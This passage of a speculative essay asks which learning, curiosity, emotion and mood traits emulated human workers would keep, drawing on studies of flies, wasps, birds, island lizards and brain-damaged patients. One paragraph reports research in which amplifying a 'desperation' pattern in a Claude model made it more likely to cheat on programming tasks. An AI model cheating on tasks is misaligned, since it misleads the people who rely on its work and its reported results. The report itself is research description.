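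An emulation population would lose this advantage much sooner, because copies inherit what their template has learned. If the job stayed the same, all later copies of one good template would start with the right behaviour and have nothing left to learn.

### What better learning costs

Even when learning is useful, its drawbacks may outweigh its benefits. In 2003, Mery and Kawecki found that fly larvae from populations that had evolved better learning were weaker competitors when food was short. The flies had this disadvantage whether or not they ever learned anything.

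Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, then tested whether using the ability harms the flies. For 24 days they kept flies on little food and made them learn to avoid pineapple and orange on alternating days. From about the twelfth day, flies from the better-learning populations laid fewer eggs than equally hungry relatives that had nothing to learn. Flies from the unselected populations, which learned little or nothing, went through the same routine without this decline, so the quinine itself can't explain it. Learning may have used up energy, or the contradictory lessons may have confused the flies about where to lay.

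An emulation's hardware already simulates the whole brain, so storing another memory probably wouldn't add much to its running cost. The time spent learning and the risk of learning something false would matter more. Replacing old lessons quickly isn't always an advantage either. *The quick are the dead* found that pheasants which were slow to reverse a learned association survived longer in the wild. It also lists mixed results from breeding experiments with other animals. Worms selected for learning about smells died sooner, though the males fathered more offspring. Guppies selected for large brains had fewer young but survived better among predators.

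### When learning stops being useful

One way to estimate how much a trait reduces fitness is to stop selecting for it and see how fast it declines. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, tried this with parasitic wasps that lay their eggs in fly pupae. The wasps were trained to associate blue or yellow with finding a host pupa, and the next day they chose between the two colours in a maze. Ten generations of selection for learning raised their score from 23 to 34, on a scale where 0 meant no sign of learning and 100 meant that every wasp chose correctly.

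The researchers then stopped selecting some populations and selected others only occasionally. At generation 32, after 22 generations without selection, the first group still scored about 17 points more than the controls, while the second group scored 25 points more. Liefting and colleagues conclude that learning was slowly declining and that better learning probably reduced fitness only slightly. The decline may be smaller than the difference between the two groups, however, because three further rounds of selection could have improved the second group's learning.

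They also checked whether the better-learning wasps lived shorter lives, stored less fat, had smaller bodies or produced fewer eggs, and detected none of these effects. The better learners may still have lived shorter lives, because their estimated death rate was 22% higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% lower to 69% higher.

Fruit flies have lost learning ability when their way of life became simpler. The New York Times (2014) reported an experiment in which the biologists Brian Hollis and Tadeusz Kawecki kept flies in monogamous pairs. Males normally search rotting fruit for females and fight off rivals. After a few dozen generations, the males in the experiment had become worse at learning. One would expect this if finding and winning mates had been a major use of learning.

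A seemingly similar loss in predatory mites had a different cause. Companies breed these mites in large numbers for pest control, feeding them a single kind of easy prey. Young mites that meet thrips, insects that are hard to catch, attack them sooner as adults. Seiter and Schausberger (2016), in *Constitutive and Operational Variation of Learning in Foraging Predatory Mites*, found that commercially bred mites learned as well as mites from a wild population, contrary to their expectation that commercial breeding had weakened this ability. But mites whose ancestors had eaten only pollen for about 50 generations no longer learned at all.

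The pollen diet had probably suppressed the mites' ability to learn, through a missing nutrient or through changes in how genes worked. In *Transgenerational loss and recovery of early learning ability in foraging predatory mites*, Reichert, Christiansen and colleagues (2017) fed live spider mites to pollen-reared mothers. After only three days on the new diet, the mothers laid eggs that produced young able to learn. Pollen doesn't run away, so learning may have been useless to the mites, but selection can't have removed the ability, because it couldn't have restored it in three days.

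So selection may not have removed a trait even after 50 generations in an easy environment, and a trait that no longer shows may still exist. Likewise, emulated copies that never ask questions at work might be as capable of curiosity as the person they came from, and lack only the conditions that bring it out. Conditions can also increase curiosity, as in captive apes, which are often more curious than wild ones.

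### From learning to curiosity

These experiments all test learning rather than curiosity. The flies didn't have to look for quinine, because the researchers put it in front of them. They evolved the ability to remember and use information they received without seeking it. A curious fly would have checked both fruits without prompting, and nobody measured whether the flies that learned better did this more. Dunlap's flies can no longer be tested for it, because her laboratory lost its evolved populations when it shut down during the pandemic, according to Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*.

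Curiosity and learning are linked because information is worth seeking only if the seeker can keep it and use it. If lessons go out of date before an animal can act on them, both learning and curiosity are useless. But an animal may benefit from learning from what happens to it and still have no reason to search for more, particularly if exploring is dangerous. The insect experiments are therefore better evidence about where curiosity would fail than about where it would succeed.

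*Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* discusses how selection can tune the same basic learning mechanism to different conditions, for instance by changing how quickly memories fade. Earlier research it cites applies the same idea to how large a sample an animal should take before deciding and how it should balance exploration against exploitation. If this is right, the amount an animal explores is one of the settings of its learning mechanism and should evolve along with the others.

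### Birds that explore quickly or slowly

Great tits provide more direct evidence, because biologists have measured how individual birds explore. They release a bird alone in an unfamiliar room with artificial trees and record how long it takes to visit them. Birds differ consistently in this test, and the differences are partly heritable.

In 2004 Niels Dingemanse and colleagues reported that among wild great tits in the Netherlands, fast explorers survived better in some years and slow explorers in others. In each year, the effect in males was the opposite of the effect in females. The reversals between years coincided with changes in the crop of beech nuts, an important winter food whose supply affects how hard the birds have to compete. Selection that kept changing direction in this way could have preserved both types.

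It is less clear that the birds' curiosity was what mattered. Fast explorers also tend to be bolder and more aggressive, so competition for food or territory might favour them even if they learned nothing useful. They also tend to inspect things superficially and settle into routines, while slow explorers respond more to changes in their surroundings, so the faster explorer may not be the more curious bird. The study is better evidence that varying conditions maintain a variety of temperaments than that change favours curiosity.

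Employers of emulations could preserve both cautious and adventurous types even if conditions didn't keep switching between favoring one and the other. They could store a template of each and copy whichever suited current conditions. A temperament could then go unused for a long time without being lost, as long as somebody paid for the storage and remembered what it was good for.

### Searching for the most useful tastes

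Artificial agents allow a cleaner test, since researchers can change what an agent likes without changing anything else about it. In 2010 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg ran agents with many different reward functions. A reward function, roughly an agent's set of tastes, determines how rewarding each situation is to the agent, which then learns to act so as to get more reward. The researchers looked for the reward functions that led to the highest fitness, judged by a separate measure such as how often the agents ate.

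In one experiment, agents lived on a small grid with two boxes that could contain food, and only eating counted towards fitness. In one version, neither box contained food for the first half of an agent's life, so an agent that found only eating rewarding had nothing to learn from during that time. The most successful reward functions also rewarded opening boxes, so the agents were already practised at opening them when the food arrived.

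This comes close to showing how curiosity could evolve. The search selected only for eating, but it produced a taste for opening boxes, which at first brought no food. This was not a taste for novelty in general, and it was useful because the boxes later contained food in every agent's life. If they had stayed empty, opening them would have wasted time, and the search would presumably have favoured agents that ignored them.

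The agents were also very simple: they learned from the rewards they had received and couldn't reason that a box might be useful one day. Sorg, Singh and Lewis argued in another paper that year that extra rewards of this kind compensate for an agent's limitations, and that an agent with no limits on its planning would do best if it were rewarded for fitness alone. An emulated lawyer would be somewhere in between. She doesn't need to be curious about statutes to read a new one, because she can work out that it is worth reading. But she can't predict which of a thousand obscure judgments will matter to a client next year, so if curiosity is still useful in her job, it is probably because it gets her to read a few of them anyway.

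## What emotions do, and whether an emulated worker needs them

An animal that is exploring or playing has to stop when a predator appears. Many researchers think emotions evolved to coordinate such changes. If they are right, whether an emulated worker needs fear or anger depends partly on whether her job still involves situations that call for them.

### Coordinating the rest of the mind

In *Evolutionary explanations of emotions* (1990), the psychiatrist Randolph Nesse describes emotions as specialised states that natural selection shaped to increase fitness in particular situations. Different kinds of threat go with different subtypes of fear. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions* (2000), Cosmides and Tooby explain why such states might be necessary. They think the mind consists of many specialised programs, for jobs such as recognising faces, finding food and controlling sleep.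 Some of these programs conflict, since a person can't fall asleep while running from a lion. In their account, an emotion is a higher-level program that switches some of the others on and some off, and adjusts the rest.

Their main example is the fear of being stalked. A woman walking alone at night hears a rustle. She begins to notice faint sounds she would normally ignore, and reacts to them on less evidence than usual. Hunger and pain fade. She looks for places to hide and tries to remember where she saw a tree she could climb. Practising a new skill no longer seems rewarding, which may help explain why frightened animals don't play. If something attacks her, the experience may change how she responds to danger for the rest of her life.

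Cosmides and Tooby expect selection to have produced an emotion only for situations that came up repeatedly, had a reliable structure and recognisable signs, made mistakes very harmful, and couldn't be handled by the mind's separate programs without coordination. They expect a neutral state of mind when the programs don't interfere with one another. An emulated clerk who copies figures from one form to another might spend most of her day in that state, while a lawyer with an urgent deadline, a distressed client and an unreliable colleague has more to coordinate.

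These conditions explain how an emotion arises, but an emulation would already have the emotions of the person it was copied from. According to Cosmides and Tooby, emotion programs respond to cues from the ancestral past, whatever the consequences now. An emulation working in a virtual office on the fortieth floor might be afraid to go near the window, even if a fall would be harmless. Cosmides and Tooby, like LeDoux, treat conscious feeling as a separate question.

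### Inherited or constructed

Not everyone accepts that such programs exist. Del Giudice considers the most important division in evolutionary research on emotion to be between theories that posit several specialised mechanisms and theories that deny them. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett is one of the best-known critics of inherited emotion programs. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain constantly uses concepts learned from culture to predict what the body will need and to interpret its sensations. A racing heart may be part of fear in a dark street or of excitement before a wedding.

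Barrett points out that heart rate, facial movements and brain activity vary widely between episodes of fear and overlap with those in other emotions. She argues that a single inherited program should produce more consistent responses. Cosmides and Tooby can reply that "fear" may cover several programs, each of which adapts its response to the threat. They expect the heart to speed up before flight and perhaps slow down when it is safer to stay still. Their theory is then compatible with the variation but harder to test, because almost any pattern of responses could come from some combination of programs.

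The dispute affects how easily an employer could change a worker's emotions. If fear has its own mechanism, engineers might find it and turn it down. If Barrett is right, a worker would build her fear from the same predictions and concepts she uses for everything else, so there may be nothing separate to turn down. Training might then change her fears more easily than editing her brain would. Barrett also links pleasant and unpleasant feelings to the regulation of the body's energy, so a mind with no body to regulate might feel very different from a human one.

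But an evolutionary account of emotions doesn't have to assume they are separable parts. In *Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research*, Nesse criticises treating emotions as components of a designed machine. He thinks researchers will never agree on how many emotions there are or what each is for, because evolved systems aren't organised that way. So someone can believe fear is an adaptation and still doubt that an engineer could remove it without disrupting the rest of the mind.

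Some recent studies of AI language models bear on whether a mind could acquire emotion-like states by learning. In 2025 Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. Its score rose from about 31 to 68 after it read accounts of traumatic events, and fell to about 44 after relaxation exercises. The model may only have been imitating how anxious people answer. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic found patterns of activity inside a Claude model that corresponded to emotion concepts. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks. These studies suggest that learned concepts can influence behaviour somewhat as emotions do. But the models learned from text written by people who already had emotions, whether inherited or constructed, so this isn't an independent case of emotion developing because it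 was useful.

### How readily to raise the alarm

Whatever fear is made of, we can ask how much of it would be useful. Suppose that an alarm costs *C*, mainly in lost time and energy, and that it completely prevents a harm *H* if the danger is real. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, ignoring the signs costs *pH* on average. Raising the alarm is therefore worthwhile when *pH* > *C*, or

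*p* > *C*/*H*.

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) gives the example of a noise that a lion may have made. If running away uses 100 calories and an attack would do damage equivalent to 10,000, an animal should run whenever the probability of a lion is more than 1%. The principle is named after smoke detectors, which people tolerate even though burnt toast often sets them off.

When *C* is 1 and *H* is 1,000, the threshold is 0.001. Of every thousand alarms raised at exactly that level of risk, about 999 will be false, even though the system is working as well as it can. Many alarms respond to clearer signs of danger, so the overall proportion of false alarms is lower. Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* gives two examples with the same values of *C* and *H*, in which 50% and 89% of alarms are false. In the 89% example, only one sign in ten comes from a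 real danger, and signs of danger are on average two standard deviations stronger than harmless ones.

The first row of this table uses that example, and the other rows repeat the calculation for smaller harms.

| Harm prevented, if an alarm costs 1 | Probability at which to respond | Signs that set off the alarm | Alarms that are false | Real dangers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 92% | 89% | 0.04% |
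| 100 | 0.01 | 62% | 84% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 23% | 63% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 6% | 26% | 54% |

Suppose that a fatal accident is a loss of 1,000 for an animal, but only 10 for an emulation, which can be restored from the previous evening's backup and loses just a day's work. The threshold rises from 0.001 to 0.1. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows how much protection a backup would give. With the assumptions in the table, the emulation should ignore about three quarters of the signs that would have alarmed it without a backup, and respond to the rest. Backups are therefore a reason for less fear, but in this model fear becomes useless only when the harm is no greater than the loss from an alarm.

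A backup can't undo a client's losses, so the threshold for those stays low. If a missed deadline would cost the client 1,000 and checking the date costs 1, the lawyer should check whenever the risk of a mistake exceeds 0.001. She may look anxious to her colleagues but be right to check nearly every time. But when her pay barely covers her running costs, an alarm that stops her working for an hour may be expensive, which would raise the threshold. Better information would also reduce false alarms. When Nesse makes the signs of danger four standard deviations stronger than harmless ones instead of two, the share of false alarms drops from 89% to 65%.

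An emulation's threshold for reacting to threats might partly adjust without any editing. Nesse notes that animals become less responsive to a warning sign when no harm follows it, and more responsive after each narrow escape. But an emulation restored from a backup wouldn't remember the accident, so it would have to take others' word that the accident had done little damage. *Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic* explains that individuals differ in how much evidence they need before they react to a threat, so employers could also choose calm people to copy.

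Employers would have to choose carefully when to copy a template. People who have had a panic attack tend to react as if they had met a real danger, which makes them more likely to panic again. If an employer copied a template shortly after such an attack, every copy would start work with the same lowered threshold for panic.

### Mood and changing conditions

Moods last longer than emotions, and often they aren't about anything in particular. Nettle and Bateson (2012), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood and Its Disorders*, define them as lasting states in which good or bad experiences in one situation change how readily an individual responds to good or bad events in later ones. A bird that has escaped from a hawk in the morning may be quicker to fly off in the afternoon, which is useful if hawks tend to stay in the area. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* states more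 generally that moods improve decisions to the extent that past conditions resemble future ones.

*On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States* (Trimmer, Paul and colleagues, 2013) models an animal that meets another and doesn't know whether the other is predator or prey. It gathers evidence until it is sure enough to approach or flee. The best decision depends on how likely a predator is, how fast predators move, how fast prey move, how large the meal is and how much the animal has to lose. In the model, two settings, readiness to approach and readiness to flee, are enough to account for all five factors. A mood could provide these settings, so the animal wouldn't have to weigh every factor again at each meeting. If the other animal is almost certainly a predator, or almost certainly not, the best response is automatic and gathering more evidence only wastes time.

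The model also implies that an animal in poor condition should be in a better mood. In a simplified case where deciding takes no time and fleeing always succeeds, approaching is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*M* > *pV*, where *p* is the probability of a predator, *M* is the value of the meal and *V* is the value of the animal's future. If *M* is 1 and *V* is 100, the animal should approach only when *p* is below about 1%. If the animal is close to starving and its future is worth only 1, it should approach whenever *p* is below 50%.

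Real animals sometimes behave like this. Nettle (2008) cites experiments in which severely underfed animals used more energy instead of less, and were quicker to leave cover when predators were near. Poverty alone wouldn't make anxiety the best mood for an emulation, though Bostrom imagines that the most productive one might be anxiously fixed on avoiding mistakes. An emulation that needs $10 a day and can earn $9 for certain might do better to accept a risky job that pays either $20 or nothing. A copy that will end tonight whatever happens has even less to lose. Its employer might not welcome this boldness, since the firm's money would be at risk.

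Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) propose in *Mood as Representation of Momentum* that mood tracks whether things have recently been getting better or worse. They cite a smartphone experiment with 18,420 people, in which happiness depended less on how much players had won than on whether they were doing better than expected. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* found a similar pattern in several gambling tasks.

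According to Eldar and colleagues, mood is useful because rewards often change together. After good rain, every tree in a forest may bear more fruit. An animal that is pleasantly surprised at several trees gets into a better mood, which makes the next tree's fruit seem better than it is, so the animal's expectations rise faster. The same could happen to an emulated lawyer in a recession. Suppose she expects $100 from each client, they all now pay $80, and each payment moves her expectation a fifth of the way towards what she seems to have received. Without a mood, her expectation for a client falls to $96 after one payment. If a run of disappointments makes $80 feel like $70, it falls to $94, which is closer to the $80 the client now pays.

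This only helps while her expectations are out of date. If her pay never changed, she would learn to expect it exactly, the surprises would stop, and her mood would return to neutral. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* explains that in models of this kind, mood comes to match the rate at which rewards are changing. In a job with constant rewards, that rate is zero, so mood provides no information.

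If a worker's pay varied only by luck, she would still have good and bad moods, and they would mislead her. Eldar and colleagues describe a study in which emotionally unstable people won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune. The winners later preferred the slot machines they had played while in a good mood, although the other machines were about equally good. A job with constant conditions but unpredictable results might therefore favour workers without strong moods. *Balancing consistency and flexibility* likewise suggests that predictable environments may favour consistent temperaments, while rapid change calls for states that adjust. Even in a constant job a worker would need some caution, but the employer could choose a template with roughly the right amount.

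### People who lack an emotion

Models can show when an emotion would be useful, but not what would happen to a human mind without it. Some evidence about that comes from people whose brains were damaged or developed unusually.

In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues introduced the Iowa gambling task, in which players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but carry $1,250 in penalties every ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay only $50 a card but carry $250 in penalties every ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Most healthy people gradually come to prefer the lower-paying decks. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, kept choosing the losing decks.

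Three years later the team reported that healthy players began to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad deck, and that they avoided the bad decks before they could explain why. The patients didn't sweat before these choices. Damasio took this as evidence that bodily reactions, learned from earlier losses, steer people away from bad choices even when they don't know why the choices are bad.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this interpretation in 2004. They asked healthy players more detailed questions during the game and found that players who chose well could usually say which decks were better. So the game doesn't show that people need unconscious bodily signals to choose well. They didn't test patients, so their study doesn't explain why the patients lost money.

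Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered an explanation the following year. In the original game, the bad decks look better at first because their penalties come late. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that penalties came early, patients with the same kind of damage did about as well as healthy people. The patients may have done badly in the original game because they had trouble giving up decks that had been winning. An office worker with this problem might do well in a job for years, then fail soon after its rules changed.

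Damasio's account of a patient he calls Elliot is more directly relevant to office work. After surgery for a brain tumour, Elliot still scored well on intelligence tests but seemed to feel very little. He could spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date, size or relevance. He lost his job and later went bankrupt. His case fits the idea that emotions help people decide what matters and when to stop thinking about it. But the tumour and surgery damaged tissue that may do many things, so the damage may have caused his indecision and his lack of feeling separately.

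A patient known as S.M. has a more specific deficit, because a rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdala on both sides of the brain. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported taking her to an exotic pet shop. She had always said she hated snakes, but she held one, repeatedly asked to touch more dangerous ones, and said she was curious. She also showed no fear in a haunted house. In everyday life, people had threatened her with a knife and with a gun, and the researchers thought her inability to detect danger had probably contributed. But she panicked in a later experiment when she breathed air with a high concentration of carbon dioxide, so the amygdala evidently isn't necessary for every kind of fear.

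Most of these dangers are to the body, and S.M.'s intelligence and other emotions are largely normal. Two other findings are more relevant to office work. Patients with this kind of damage tend to trust faces that other people find untrustworthy, which could be a serious weakness in a lawyer who negotiates with strangers. S.M. and another such patient also lacked the usual reluctance to take gambles that could lose them money. This might help or hurt an investor, depending on whether her clients were too cautious to begin with.

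Pain is the clearest case of a feeling that protects the body. Nesse writes that people born unable to feel it die in early adulthood, although his source dates from 1963 and medical care has improved since. Nesse and Schulkin also treat such conditions as evidence that pain motivates people to escape injury and avoid it later. Geneticists who studied the condition in Pakistan had first heard of a boy who put knives through his arms as a street performance. He died after jumping off a roof, shortly before his fourteenth birthday. Low anxiety can also be dangerous. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* cites evidence that people with unusually little anxiety die earlier than average, partly because of accidents when they are young. An emulation whose body couldn't be injured would avoid these dangers.

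In 2019 Abdella Habib and colleagues described a 66-year-old retired teacher in Scotland who had felt almost no pain in her life and was hardly ever anxious. She often burned or cut herself without noticing, and she reported memory lapses, such as losing her train of thought. She is only one person, and her mutations affect a chemical system with many functions. But her career in teaching, which requires attention to other people, suggests that a worker may need much less pain and worry than most people have.

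### Priorities, effort and promises

Pain, disgust at rotten food and fear of heights would probably lose most of their use in a virtual office. If they rarely arose there, selection on them would be relaxed. Worry about a deadline would still be useful, because it makes a lawyer put a dull but urgent document ahead of an interesting one. But the two kinds of emotion may share some brain mechanisms. S.M.'s brain damage affected her responses to both snakes and strangers, so an engineer who removed a useless fear might also remove some useful suspicion.

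Moods can also help people decide how long to keep trying. *Depression and anxiety* describes another model by Trimmer and colleagues, in which an individual can find out whether conditions are good only by trying. The best rule is to keep going after successes and to stop for a while after failures. A few individuals fail through bad luck in good conditions, stop trying, and never discover their mistake. A firm with a thousand emulated salespeople could avoid this by comparing their results. If 20 had sold nothing all week and the other 980 were doing well, a manager could tell the 20 they had been unlucky. The firm's records would then partly replace mood as a guide to conditions. They would be less help to a lawyer working on a kind of case nobody had tried before.

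Other emotions affect whether people can rely on one another. In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argues that emotions help people by committing them to act against their immediate interests. Suppose a man owns a $200 briefcase and would lose $300 in earnings if he took a thief to court. A thief who knows that the man only does what pays can take the briefcase safely, but one who knows that theft would make him furious enough to sue anyway will probably leave it alone. Guilt can work in a similar way. A person who would feel too guilty to cheat can be trusted with money that nobody can monitor, so she may get jobs that a more calculating person would not.

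This works only if other people can recognise the emotion and it is hard to fake. Frank thinks that blushing, facial expressions and other signs that people can't fully control make honest dispositions partly visible. Emulations might have other ways to establish trust. An employer could record everything a copy did, and a template whose copies cheated might get no more work. Software could also hold a payment until both sides had kept their promises. These arrangements would replace some of the benefits of guilt, but only for conduct that somebody could describe in advance and observe.

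Short-lived copies make Frank's argument more relevant. A copy that will end tonight can't gain from a good reputation tomorrow and has little to fear from dismissal. If its employer can't monitor it fully, the employer has to depend on its loyalty to the template or on its conscience. Mind reading, which Bostrom and Hanson both discuss, would make blushing unnecessary as a signal. But it could make a conscience more valuable, because employers could confirm that a worker had one before copying her. They might be less keen to copy people who pursue a grievance even when doing so hurts them, since the grievance could well be against the employer.

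## What happens in animals when the old pressures end

An emulated lawyer would have inherited her fears from ancestors who met snakes and cliffs, but she would work where neither could hurt her. Many animals are in a similar position. Their ancestors reached an island without predators or a cave without light, or people put them in cages and fed them. Biologists can compare these animals with relatives that still face the old conditions to see which behaviours have lasted. The breeding experiments on learning in flies and wasps ran for a few dozen generations, but some of these comparisons cover hundreds of thousands of years.

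### Behaviours that outlast their use

*The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) reviews such behaviours in many species, including the California ground squirrel. Some populations of the squirrel have lived for 70,000 to 300,000 years without the snakes that hunted their ancestors, yet they have kept all of the anti-snake behaviours to some degree. They still throw loose soil at snakes, can tell snake species apart, and are wary of sticks that look like snakes. Over the same period, their resistance to snake venom has fallen.

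Biologists know exactly when the danger ended for some Trinidadian guppies, because they moved the fish themselves from a place with many predators to one with few. After 16 years, or about 50 generations, the males were more brightly coloured and the females reproduced differently, but the fish still formed schools as their ancestors had. This is surprising because a guppy in a school is less able to defend a patch of food, so schooling should have come to do more harm than good. In another population, defences against predators did decline after about 100 generations, so 50 may have been too few.

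Rayner and colleagues suggest several reasons why behaviour might last longer than bodily defences. A squirrel throws soil only when it sees a snake. The behaviour is almost no burden to a squirrel that never sees one, and squirrels that lack it do no better. But a squirrel's blood has to contain the proteins that neutralise venom even if a snake never bites it.

A useless behaviour may also persist because it shares nerve circuits with behaviours the animal still needs. In Hawaii, a parasitic fly finds male field crickets by their song, and several cricket populations have evolved silent wings. The silent males still rub their wings together as if singing. In some populations they put as much effort into it as ever after about 50 generations, although the movement uses a lot of energy. The nerve circuits that produce it also take part in other behaviours, so a mutation that stopped it might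 disrupt something important.

The third reason is that differences in behaviour depend less on genes than differences in body shape do. Breeders estimate the change from one generation to the next as

*R* = *h*² × *S*,

where *S* is the difference between the chosen parents and the average of their generation, and *h*² is the share of the variation that parents pass on through their genes. If the chosen parents play for 10 minutes a day less than average and *h*² is 0.2, their young will play for about 2 minutes less. This would not protect a useless habit in emulations, because copies inherit learned habits too.

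Rayner and colleagues admit nobody has tested quantitatively whether behaviour lasts longer than bodily traits. Their collection of cases may exaggerate the difference, since biologists are more likely to write about an animal that defends itself against an absent enemy than about one that has stopped. They also say most proposed explanations lack direct evidence.

There is better evidence that behaviours fade faster when they put an animal at a disadvantage than when they are harmless. In some insects and related animals, females have evolved to reproduce without mating. Any males that still appear father few or no offspring, so whether they court makes no difference to selection. For females, mating wastes time and energy that they could put into eggs. A review cited by Rayner and colleagues found that males tend to keep their courtship and mating behaviour much longer than females. Both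 sexes lost the use of mating at the same time, so the difference is probably due to the greater disadvantage of mating for females. In laboratory populations of a fruit fly that reproduced without males, the females' readiness to mate also declined quickly, though more in some populations than in others.

### Island tameness

Darwin noticed that animals on remote islands often let people walk right up to them. Biologists call this island tameness, and they usually measure it by flight distance, which is how close a person can get before the animal flees.

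Brock, Bednekoff and colleagues (*Evolution of antipredator behavior in an island lizard species, Podarcis erhardii*, 2015) measured how close a person could get to 913 wall lizards before they fled, on 37 Greek islands and at one mainland site. The same person, always in the same clothes, walked straight towards each lizard at a steady pace. The lizards fled at 1.8 metres on average, and from further away on islands with more kinds of predator. Rising seas had cut some small islands off from larger ones that still had many predators. Lizards on the small islands let the person come about 68 centimetres closer than those on the larger islands did.

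Flight distances also tended to be shorter on islands that had been separate for longer, even when Brock and colleagues accounted for the predators now present. But this pattern depended heavily on two islands. Lizards on Mando, cut off for only four years, fled when the observer was about 2.7 metres away, while those on Chtenia, cut off for about 450,000 years, let the observer come within a metre.

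The result holds in more than one species. Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, compared 66 lizard species from five continents and many islands. Island species had shorter flight distances than mainland species of similar size, and among the 25 island species, those living further from the mainland had shorter flight distances.

Ground squirrels kept their reactions to snakes while island lizards became less wary, perhaps because the two behaviours occur at different rates. A squirrel with no snakes around rarely has to react to one, but a lizard on an island without predators still sees sheep, seabirds and people, and each time it runs from one of them it loses time for feeding and basking. An emulation's fear of heights would be like the squirrel's reaction if she never saw a drop, and more like the lizard's if she often saw one from her virtual office window.

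An animal can also keep its fear while its flight distance shrinks. The lizards on Chtenia still ran eventually. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of island animals, describes chipmunks on an island in Lake Michigan that were less vigilant than mainland chipmunks. Both groups still adjusted their vigilance to their surroundings. The island chipmunks seem to have kept the whole mechanism but to need more evidence of danger before they respond.

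Island animals do not always become tame. *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards* reports that 58% of 146 lizards escaped when researchers chased them on seven islands, compared with 14% of 160 on the nearby mainland. The paper's subtitle raises the possibility that too many scientists had been collecting specimens on the islands, in which case the islands were not safe. *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness* describes island rattlesnakes that defend themselves more readily than expected.

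It can also be hard to tell whether an island animal has lost a defence or never had one. Lizards native to the Balearic Islands don't react to the scent of snakes that might eat them. *From tameness to wariness* concludes that either they lost the ability or their ancestors never evolved it.

### Learned or inherited

Brock and colleagues measured flight distance only in the wild, so their results can't show how much of the tameness is inherited. A lizard that nothing has ever chased might let people approach even if its genes were the same as a mainland lizard's. Researchers can separate the effects of inheritance and experience by raising island and mainland animals under the same conditions.

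Christopher Jolly and colleagues studied the loss of predator avoidance in northern quolls, small carnivorous marsupials from Australia. In 2003, conservationists moved some quolls to an island without cats or dingoes. Thirteen generations later, the island quolls showed no aversion to the scent of either predator. Mainland quolls avoided it, and so did their captive-born young, which had never met a cat or a dingo. The mainland quolls' aversion therefore doesn't depend on experience, so the island quolls probably lost theirs through evolution.

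Thirteen generations is a short time compared with the squirrels' hundreds of thousands of years. One possible reason for the difference is that the squirrels still had other predators. According to the biologist Daniel Blumstein, an animal may keep its defences against an absent predator if they are part of a general vigilance that it needs against others. The quolls had lost most of their predators at once. Chance may also have contributed, because only a few dozen animals founded the island populations.

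If Blumstein is right, a useless fear would be more likely to persist in an emulation that still needed other fears. An emulated lawyer's fear of snakes might survive because it relied on the same mechanisms as her useful suspicion of strangers. Engineers who could separate the two might remove the fear of snakes without harming her work.

Even a response that appears only when triggered can disappear quickly. Rayner and colleagues describe an experiment that tested whether chemicals from fish changed how water fleas hatched from old eggs in lake mud reacted to light. The chemicals changed the reaction in six of ten family lines from a period with many fish, but in only one of ten from about a decade later, when there were few fish. With so few lines, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time. It is also possible that detecting the chemicals puts a water flea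 at a disadvantage even when there are no fish.

### Life in caves

The Mexican tetra lives in rivers and also in caves, where it has evolved to be blind. River fish swim in schools, but cavefish don't. In 2013 Johanna Kowalko and colleagues crossed the two forms to find out why. Blindness explained part of the difference, since these fish need to see each other to form a school. But the hybrids' tendency to school also varied for reasons unrelated to vision, so cavefish have lost some of their inclination to school as well as their sight.

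Cavefish also fight less and sleep far less than river fish, and they spend much of their time searching for food. Short sleep has evolved separately in several caves. Food is scarce there, so a fish may need the time it would otherwise spend sleeping or fighting to find enough to eat. This is perhaps the closest natural parallel to an emulation whose pay barely covers its running costs, because time is more valuable in a cave.

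But some of the lost sleep may be a side effect of sharper senses, which weakens the parallel. Cavefish have more sensitive organs for detecting movements in the water, which help them find food in the dark. In one cave population, fish slept more after researchers disabled those organs. Cavefish also still sleep, presumably because they need to.

Animals that live in the dark can keep behaviours that depend on light. Atlantic mollies have lived in caves for up to 10,000 years, and Rayner and colleagues report that the males still choose mates by sight when researchers test them in the light. Their eyes still work. They can't choose mates this way in permanent darkness, so the preference itself does them little harm.

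### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness, a project that his colleague Lyudmila Trut later led. The foxes' ancestors had lived in captivity for about 50 years, according to *Human Social Evolution*, but most of the foxes were still afraid of people, aggressive towards them, or both. In each generation the breeders chose roughly the tamest 10% as parents. They also bred a separate line for aggression.

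The two lines are now very different. The researchers score a fox by how it reacts to a gloved hand, with higher scores for friendlier foxes. *Effect of selection for behavior on the blood glucose level in foxes* gives scores after more than 60 years of selection:

| Line | Score in the glove test |
|---|---|
| Bred for tameness | +4 to +4.5 |
| Not bred for behaviour | −0.75 to +1 |
| Bred for aggression | −2.5 to −3.5 |

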